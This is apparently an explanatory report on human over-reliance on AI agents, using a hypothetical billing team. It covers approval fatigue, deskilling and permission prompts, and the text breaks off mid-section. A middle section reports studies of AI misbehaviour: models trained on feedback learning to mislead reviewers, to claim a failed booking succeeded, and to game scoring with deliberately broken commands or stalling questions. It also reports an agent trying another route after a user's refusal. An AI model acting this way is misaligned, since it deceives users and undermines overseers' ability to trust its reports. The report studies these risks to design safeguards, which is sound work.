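# Safeguards against human over-reliance on AI agents: verification, comprehension and cognitive offloading

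## What over-reliance on an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, with little human direction between steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service. Over-reliance on an agent means relying on it beyond what it can do well, for example by accepting a wrong result or approving a harmful action. Psychologists and engineers studied the same behaviour in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their research.

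In a hypothetical example, a team of six maintains the billing service at a company that sells subscriptions. The service calculates what each customer owes, charges their card and records the payment. An agent now does most of the programming. A team member describes a change in a sentence or two, such as letting customers switch plans mid-month. The agent reads the existing code, writes new code, runs the tests and deploys the result (puts it into live use). Before some steps it stops and shows an approval prompt, a request for permission to take a particular action. The team members answer the prompts, look over the finished work and take the blame when a customer pays too much.

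### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot gives this team text, which has no effect on the billing service until somebody reads it and acts on it. An agent acts on the service directly, without that pause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, describes how this affects the person in charge.

An agent now takes many intermediate steps between the request and the result, and an early mistake affects the later ones. It may call a real tool with the wrong settings, or misreport what the tool returned, and then build the rest of its plan on the error. Checking only the final result will not reliably catch this. Along the way, agents can also delete files, expose private data or make payments that nobody authorised. These actions can do more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat window, for example by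 wrongly charging a customer.

An agent also produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them carefully, so users skip some of them, knowingly or not. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are usually sensible, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests leave out an important case.

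The user's position changes too, because they are now both customer and supervisor. The person who asked for mid-month plan changes and wants them live by Friday must also judge whether the agent's work is safe to deploy.

People learned to cope with search engines and may learn to cope with agents too, but there is good reason to expect the second adjustment to be harder. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. Experiments are needed to show whether people will adjust despite this difference.

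### Four outcomes

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, distinguish reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel, because other pressures also affect whether people rely on a system. For example, a developer who distrusts an agent may still approve its work because the deadline is an hour away. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also treat over-reliance as behaviour, usually unintended. They include both accepting wrong output and handing over a decision that one should have kept.

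The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting work that was right. Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI system's work when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong.

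| | The user accepts the work | The user rejects or corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is right** | Appropriate reliance: a sound fix to the invoices goes live | Under-reliance: the team discards a sound fix and writes its own |
| **The agent is wrong** | Over-reliance: a faulty fix goes live and customers pay too much | Appropriate reliance: the reviewer finds the fault and sends the fix back |

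The table is a simplification, because reliance often comes in degrees, as Lee and See point out, and a large code change can be right in most places and wrong in one. The four cells are still useful because an experiment can measure how often each one occurs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people who received advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials. Out of every 100 trials, participants followed correct advice in about 54 and rejected it in about 21. They followed wrong advice in about 15 and rejected it in about 10. Their reliance was therefore appropriate about 64% of the time.

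Across the four versions of the interface in the experiment, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the bare advice to 66.9% with the most detailed display. Both scores are below the 75% that a participant would have got by accepting everything without looking. The increase came from people accepting advice more often, but they became no better at telling good advice from bad.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, explains why researchers increasingly try to avoid this problem with counting outcomes. A user who agrees with a correct suggestion may have examined it, or may agree with everything. To tell the difference, researchers in most of the experiments asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI system's advice, then recorded whether they changed their minds. People who work with agents rarely produce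 their own answer first. Nobody on the billing team writes their own version of the code to compare with the agent's, so a good record of approvals may reflect careful review or just a good agent, and the difference shows when the agent is wrong.

Under-reliance is sometimes more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. People passed up 3.9% of the chances to adopt a correct answer, and they abandoned a correct answer of their own because of wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had one. But the rate of abandoning correct answers rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

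The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about ASHAs, India's community health workers. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer from the chatbot falls back on her training and her colleagues, so the patient gets the care that was available before, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Similarly, in billing, rejecting a good fix wastes an afternoon, while deploying a bad one takes money from customers. The argument is weaker where the old way of working was poor, because falling back on it then also does harm.

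Two neighbouring problems lie outside the subject. One is emotional attachment to chatbots, which Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish from over-reliance on a task. The other is deliberate misuse, such as using an agent to commit fraud. (The older automation literature often writes "misuse" where it means over-reliance, with no suggestion of bad intent.)

### Why attention slips

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's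 attention. A developer who answers an agent's prompts between meetings is in this situation.

The review found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The studies it reviewed predate AI agents, so it is unclear what training could do for a team reviewing code, but the findings give reason to doubt that a reminder to "check carefully" will achieve much.

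People who stop watching closely also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around them. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes the most widely used account of it, Endsley's model, which has three levels. The first is perception, as when a member of the billing team notices that the number of card charges has jumped since the last deployment. Comprehension means working out that the new code repeats a charge whenever the bank is slow to reply. Projection means foreseeing that several hundred customers will have paid twice by morning. Each level depends on the one before it, and a person who has spent the day approving prompts may not have reached even the first.

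### Offloading and outsourcing

People hand over both attention and thinking to an agent. Handing mental work to a tool is called cognitive offloading, and it is older than computers. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone.

In *Offloading?*, Kirschner objects to calling most uses of AI "offloading". Someone who solves a mathematical problem on paper is offloading when they write down intermediate results so that they don't have to remember them, because they are still doing the thinking. Someone who asks an AI system to write the code or draft the argument hands over the reasoning and receives only the product, which Kirschner calls outsourcing. Asking for criticism of one's own draft is not outsourcing, because the writer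 has already done the composing.

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) restates the distinction between offloading and outsourcing in terms of two kinds of effort. Some effort is incidental to a task, such as remembering where a programming language requires brackets, and some is part of the task itself, such as working out what a customer owes after changing plans mid-month. Offloading means handing over the incidental effort, while outsourcing means handing over the reasoning. An experienced programmer can leave the brackets to an agent and still work out the logic, but a beginner often can't yet tell the two kinds of effort apart and hands over both.

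The line between offloading and outsourcing is blurrier than Kirschner makes it sound. His essay describes the calculator both as a tool that leaves the thinking to its user and as a device to which people outsource arithmetic. Network for Quality Digital Education's *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026) classes outsourcing as the detrimental kind of offloading, whereas Kirschner treats the two as separate. Under either definition, a team still has to work out which parts of the work it needs to keep doing in order to supervise the rest.

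### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in chemical plants and cockpits. She begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate everything they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

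Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may be out of practice by the time something goes wrong, when the situation calls for more than average ability. Taking over also requires current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

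Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge reported from earlier experiments that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator can judge only whether those decisions look acceptable.

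Bainbridge's irony is that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over from it. The most successful systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because ordinary work no longer provides any practice. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

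Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony now applies to AI agents, and that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They call the evidence "emerging", which is fair. Mistakes in software can be easier to undo than mistakes in a chemical reactor, because a team can often restore yesterday's code and take time to think about the problem, although reversing ten thousand card payments is harder.

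### Three ways the billing service can fail

Suppose an AI agent is clearing old test accounts out of the customer database and asks permission to run a delete command. The command's filter is too broad and also matches paying customers. The developer on duty has answered prompts all afternoon, all harmless, and presses "approve". The command deletes the customers' records within seconds. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, is a likely cause. The team lacked verification, since nobody found out whether this particular action was correct and acceptable.

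Suppose instead that every approval was reasonable. The code for mid-month plan changes passes its tests and runs without apparent problems until spring, when customers who switch plans twice in one month start being charged twice. Nobody on the team can say how the program calculates the charge. They can ask the agent, but they cannot judge its explanation. The team lacks comprehension, meaning enough knowledge of how the code works to explain, change or repair it. Sankaranarayanan describes such code as something people own legally but not cognitively. In an experiment with 78 novice programmers, 77% of those who had built a program with unrestricted AI help later failed to repair it without AI, compared with 39% of those who had been required to explain the AI's code before using it. The experiment was a single two-hour session, and a professional team's understanding may decline more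 slowly or for other reasons.

The third failure is deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or the failure to form one, because a tool now does the work that exercised it. It can happen even when the agent's code is correct. Suppose that a year later, the two people who wrote the original billing service have left, and the newer team members have never written such code by hand. The agent then keeps getting a change in tax law wrong. The team can see that the totals are off but could not write a correct version, so they cannot tell whether the agent's fifth attempt is better than its fourth. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that people acquire skills through practice, so handing the practice to AI "will almost certainly compromise" learning them. They distinguish these skills from basic capacities such as working memory, so a team can forget how to write a billing service without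 becoming less intelligent.

A better approval prompt might have saved the customer records. It would have done little to prevent the double charges, because each step that led to them looked acceptable at the time, and it would not have helped a team that had stopped writing code.

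## Sorting safeguards by kind of risk and time horizon

A team choosing safeguards needs to know which failure each one prevents and how soon that failure would do harm. On the billing team, the delete command did its damage within seconds, the double charges did not appear until spring, and having nobody who could write billing code became a problem only after a year. In the grid below, the rows are kinds of risk and the columns are how long a harm takes to appear. "Within a task" means the minutes or hours between a request and its result, "over a project" means weeks or months, and "over years" means long enough for staff to leave and be replaced. The grid is new to this report but borrows from three published schemes.

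| | Within a task | Over a project | Over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors that pass unchecked** | Harm: one approved command deletes live records. Borne by: customers and the developer on duty. Safeguards: reviewing the plan first, a stop before irreversible actions, automated tests. | Harm: reviewers approve more and more quickly, and faults build up. Borne by: customers and the team that has to trace the faults. Safeguards: planted errors, breaks and rotation, audits of past approvals. | Harm: the company treats an approval as proof of safety and cuts back on checking. Borne by: everyone who depends on the service. Safeguards: reviewers who gain nothing from a quick release, audits by outsiders. |
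| **Lost comprehension** | Harm: a developer accepts a change they could not explain. Borne by: the developer, who answers for it. Safeguards: predicting the result beforehand, explaining the code before accepting it. | Harm: nobody can repair the code for switching plans. Borne by: the team and the customers who pay twice. Safeguards: walking through the agent's code together, a record of who decided what and why. | Harm: the people who knew the system have left. Borne by: the company and later staff. Safeguards: at least two people who know each part, a proper handover. |
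| **Lost skill** | Harm: a person does worse once the AI help stops. Borne by: that person. Safeguard: trying the task before asking the agent. | Harm: work by hand becomes slower. Borne by: workers, and customers during an outage. Safeguards: regular practice without AI, unassisted tests. | Harm: newcomers never learn the work, so nobody can take over from the agent. Borne by: newcomers, the company and its customers. Safeguards: training that includes work without AI, retraining for experts. |

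A planted error is a mistake that somebody puts into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. An unassisted test is a task that a person does without AI to find out what they can still do alone.

The top left cell has the widest choice of ready-made tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several that operators can choose from based on the length of the task and the stakes, including changing a proposed action before it runs and redirecting the agent partway through. The right-hand column has the least evidence, because few teams have worked with agents for long enough.

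The people who suffer a harm are often not the ones who would pay to prevent it. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed cancer specialists through their first year with an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026). When one specialist asked for time to practise planning by hand, a hospital administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

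### The published schemes

The columns come mainly from Ibrahim and colleagues, who sort the harms of over-reliance by when they appear and whom they affect. For an individual, the near-term harm is a serious error, as when lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases a language model had invented. In the long term, people may lose both the skill and the motivation to solve problems alone. For an institution such as a hospital, the near-term harm might be introducing AI diagnosis without adequate procedures for checking it, and the long-term harm might be reorganising whole departments around the system with less human oversight. The scheme also includes harms to society, such as increasingly similar writing, but the grid omits these because one team can do little about them.

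Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Errors and lost skill are in separate rows because either problem can occur without the other. A tired developer who approves one bad command has over-relied on the agent without being dependent on it. Someone who no longer writes code may be dependent on the agent even if they have only ever accepted sound code from it.

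Losing some skills matters more than losing others. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and which people use for reasoning, writing and judgement all at once.

This scheme has only two horizons, so it has no separate category for a project that goes wrong over several months. It classifies remedies separately, by whether they change the model, the product or the user, and doesn't match them to horizons. The evidence also leans towards sudden harms. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. People can report an invented court case as an incident,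 but usually not a slow decline in diagnostic skill, so incident counts provide little evidence about the lower two rows of the grid.

Mitchell and colleagues classify safeguards instead of harms, and most of the safeguards in the grid appear somewhere in their six categories:

- Strategic friction makes users think before or while the agent works, for example by having them record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
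- Decision design settles which actions need a person's approval and groups related actions so that the person can review them together.
- Behavioural monitoring looks for signs of careless review, such as review times that stay flat while the agent's work becomes more complex.
- Training and exercises include regular work without AI and practice in reading AI output sceptically.
- Workload and scheduling covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
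- Role design gives the job of oversight to people who are competent to do it and who do not benefit from saying yes.

They then split the safeguards by who introduces them and what kind of support they give. An agent's developer can build in some of them, while the organisation that deploys the agent has to arrange the others. Some safeguards keep the overseer engaged in the moment, and others maintain critical skills over time. The split between developer and deployer matters in practice for the billing team, which can schedule breaks tomorrow but may have to wait for the developer to change how the agent presents a plan.

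Mitchell and colleagues also set their six categories against six goals, such as preventing fatigue and supporting judgement. They found at least one relevant safeguard for 34 of the 36 combinations, so the comparison does little to help a team choose between safeguards. They call the result an organising device, not a definitive taxonomy. More usefully, they note that an indirect safeguard like a planted error can reveal that a reviewer has stopped paying attention, but it improves the reviewing only if a miss leads to a further step, such as a break or retraining.

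All six goals concern the overseer's state of mind. Understanding how the agent's output works is not one of them, and is mentioned mainly as a benefit of practising without AI. The scheme also does not specify who is harmed when a safeguard is missing, or how soon.

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and more practical. It gives AI product designers a procedure to follow. They first ask what mistakes the system makes, how easily users can spot them, what damage would follow and which users are most at risk. Rare mistakes also count as a risk, since they may be harder to notice. The designers then try to give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signal when they should verify its output, and make verification easier.

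Microsoft warns that remedies can backfire. An explanation can increase trust even when it is wrong, and the mere presence of sources can also increase trust. In its framework, Microsoft therefore asks product teams to test their remedies on users, including by measuring how accurately and quickly people complete a task.

All three design goals belong in the top row of the grid, mostly in its first column. The framework covers AI output that draws on a reliable source, such as a database or search results. It describes the risk as higher when a system can act before the user reviews the action, but it does not cover agents at length. It also lists lack of expertise as a risk factor but does not address the possibility that using the product might cause it. A developer who was an expert when the billing team adopted its agent may be in the high-risk group three years later. According to *Brainrot*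 (2026), the AI industry and the technical research literature also overlook deskilling.

None of the three schemes has a separate category for lost comprehension. It has its own row in the grid because a team can have skilled programmers and careful reviewers and still own code that nobody can explain.

### Safeguards that work in one row and fail in another

Suppose the billing team writes a thorough set of automated tests. The tests can catch a wrong total before it reaches a customer, even if nobody on the team understands the code that produced it. But the team won't learn how the program calculates a charge just by seeing the tests pass.

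Practice, by contrast, can preserve skills over time but doesn't prevent immediate mistakes. A developer who writes one billing calculation by hand every week will probably keep the skill, but could still approve a delete command with too broad a filter. Being able to explain every line of the code wouldn't prevent that mistake either if the developer approved the command without reading it.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment outside software in which conversations with an AI system helped people reject false claims. However, the participants did not learn the methods for detecting such claims and came to rely on the system to confirm their judgements. A team that asks a second agent to review the first one's code may similarly end up with fewer faults but even less practice at finding them.

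The risks don't sort neatly by time horizon either. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found some loss of unaided performance within minutes, although loss of skill might be expected to be slow. Careless approval can look like a momentary lapse when it is a habit that took months to form.

Ehsan and colleagues watched such a habit develop. Their study of 42 participants at a five-site hospital system included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people talked through their work as they did it. The AI system was a success by the hospital's usual measures, since planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But a dosimetrist (the specialist who works out the radiation dose) who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. "It looks good enough," she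 said. The hospital's measures didn't capture this change because no errors followed.

By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said that they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because the study had no comparison group and the decline in skill was inferred from the dosimetrists' own accounts and one informal exercise. Still, it shows how a team that watches only speed and quality could miss the early stage of a problem.

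The columns therefore show when a harm appears, which may be long after its cause. A team that wants to avoid becoming slower at manual work by month nine has to start practising it well before then, while all its figures still look good.

### How lost skill weakens verification

The risks in these rows also affect one another. A developer who has not written billing code for two years finds the agent's version harder to follow, so losing skill also reduces comprehension. Someone who cannot follow the code does not know which case the tests have left out, and the code goes live with that case untested. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which people who lose the ability to solve problems alone also become worse at judging how far to trust the system.

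The influence can also run the other way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a decline that begins when agents produce more work than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, while repeated approval requests turn review into a reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills and knowledge that oversight requires. The paper calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can start long before any particular failure gets through.

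Evidence from the cancer clinics partly supports the link between skill and verification. Experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the AI system, and one senior doctor ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced colleagues sometimes felt safe even in complex cases. But one physicist said that after a few months all the system's suggestions had begun to look right to him, "even when they're not perfect". Experience may therefore not protect people indefinitely.

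That study did not measure every step from lost skill to a missed error, and the quality of the treatment plans stayed acceptable throughout. A team can also interrupt this process at some steps. For example, an automatic comparison of the amounts charged with the amounts owed will reveal a double charge even if every programmer is out of practice. But someone still has to know what customers should owe and repair the code.

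### Whether careless approvals train the agent

The risks so far involve changes in people, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless oversight could also change the agent. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents by measures such as how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. An alert overseer might question a doubtful plan, while a tired one approves it because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts careless approvals as successes too, training can favour output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are quick to skim. This output makes careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even less informative.

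This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever easily measured approval diverges from correct and well-examined work, which is hard to measure. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some of its parts than for others.

The best-supported part is that training for approval can make wrong work more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long texts. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In a pilot study for the programming problems, reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, so the researchers approximated human approval by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

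Real reviewers then had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs the model wrote after the training than of those it wrote before, although the programs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points, and the share of wrong answers about the texts by 24.1 points. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, and the trained model's code was harder to read. A billing team that approves code because its tests pass could miss such faults. But the models were small ones from 2024, and the time pressure came from the experiment rather than from months of supervising an agent.

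*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a situation closer to that of an agent. In one scenario, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned it. Training on this feedback taught the assistant to claim that the booking had succeeded. The users were also language models, so the result shows what such feedback can teach an assistant, but not how often real customers give it.

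In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, along with other changes. A small trial before the release had not revealed the problem, because participants seemed to like the new version. However, these users were rating a chatbot's replies, not authorising an agent's actions.

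The other case is a coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains the model on real users' reactions, sometimes releasing a new version after only five hours. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples and so never penalised them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor found and corrected both problems. In each, a working agent exploited the way its developer scored user feedback, but neither problem depended on an inattentive reviewer.

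Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial benchmark because they want to get something done, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that users notice. However, one of the company's measures of improvement is how often the agent's edits remain in the code, which includes edits that nobody has read. Most of the feedback also arrives within an hour, while the billing team's double charges would not appear until spring.

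Mitchell and colleagues also cite *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the Claude chatbot, as evidence that people rate conversations favourably even when the AI may be distorting their beliefs or decisions. The study found moderate or severe potential for such distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software development. It did not measure careless code review, so it offers little evidence for or against the loop in software work.

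None of these studies followed the full feedback loop, in which overseers grow careless, their approvals enter the training data, and the resulting agent makes them more careless still. The effect could also be weak for coding agents. Jackson and colleagues say that developers train coding models mainly in simulated environments, where user approval need not be the measure of success. The loop therefore remains a plausible conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers check approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before training on them. For instance, a developer could give less weight to approvals from reviewers who keep missing planted errors.

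## Approval prompts and the limits of human attention

The delete command that wiped out the billing team's customer records went through an approval prompt first. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026. This safeguard works only if the person answering can tell a harmful action from a harmless one and is still paying attention when the harmful one arrives.

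### What the person sees

Suppose the billing agent takes "test account" to mean any account without a card charge in the past 90 days. It writes a command to delete all such accounts and pauses for approval. The developer sees the text of the command, the name of the database, and buttons to approve, approve and stop asking, or refuse. They can tell that the agent wants to delete accounts, as requested, but not how many accounts match, that some belong to customers who pay once a year, or whether last night's backup ran. Querying the database would reveal the first two, but it takes several minutes, and this is one of dozens of prompts.

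Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In the paper's example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was asked to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about that editing command in future. Short commands can be just as opaque, because approving a project's set-up script means approving whatever somebody has put in it.

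Refusing a request isn't always enough to control what an agent does, either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from an agent. The agent stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach.

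### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran an experiment on how 1,053 paid professional testers answered approval prompts. It published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most prompts, so the company had an interest in the outcome.

A research vendor hired testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's response. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

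The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and missed only 6 that a tester stopped, so adding a tester's review would have raised the total from 937 to 943. By subtraction, both missed the other 110.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may be over-represented among the late prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

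The testers also had no code or customers of their own to lose. People have less reason to refuse a destructive command in an environment they think is disposable. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more willing to grant them in a controlled or isolated environment. But knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more careful, and the commands were more obviously dangerous than the billing team's faulty filter. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers stop harmful commands on their own live systems. The experiment still shows that people can miss obvious danger most of the time, and that the automated check did far better on the same commands.

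Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many are clicking reflexively, but if nearly all the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may do so because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently willing to reject something they can read and judge.

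### Why people switch prompts off

Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. Some users turn on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do everything without asking, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 33.6% said they skim requests, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. Almost half said they read requests carefully, but people are not reliable judges of their own attention.

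Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Many users have also written rules that let any Python program run unasked, which in effect permits almost anything. A rule made in a hurry stays in force afterwards. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so it is a poor basis for widening an agent's permissions.

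Setting rules calmly in advance might work better than answering prompts one by one. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

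The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that answered every prompt and 54% in the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still reached them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were shown. They answered fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

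It is unclear why participants approved so much, because the three designs differed in several ways and no real money or data was at stake. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Every action involving private information in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything people had requested, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. "Never delete from the live customer table" would protect the billing team better than "ask before deleting", which leaves the decision to the tired developer.

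### Fewer prompts, sorted by reversibility and damage

A team that wants fewer prompts has to decide which ones to keep. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence of three steps. The system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then runs anything on a list of low-risk actions, and asks a person about the remainder. To draw up the lists, the team considers whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The billing team might sort its actions like this:

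| | Little damage if wrong | Serious damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Editing code in a working copy: run without asking | Releasing a new invoice page that the team can withdraw: automated check, then a review with other changes |
| **Hard to undo** | Emailing a test invoice to a colleague: automated check | Deleting customer records or charging cards: forbid, or ask a person |

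Coarse categories block safe actions and annoy users, while very fine ones are tedious to maintain. A command's name is also a poor guide to its category. Deleting a table, for example, is easy to undo only if somebody has tested the backup. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that the prompt should show whether and how the user can reverse an action. Their respondents already try to sort requests this way, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

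Teams can also make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts or discards them. It interrupts the user for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because reading can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. A file system can't reverse effects outside it, such as a card payment that has already reached the bank.

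### Showing consequences instead of commands

The prompts that remain should help the person decide. For the delete command, a useful prompt might read: "This will permanently delete 4,312 accounts. 790 of them paid an invoice in the past year. There is no tested backup." This information has to come from the database and the backup system, since an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably misdescribe it too.

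*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on requests that can look harmless in isolation. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the prompt does not show that sending the file would break the user's restriction.

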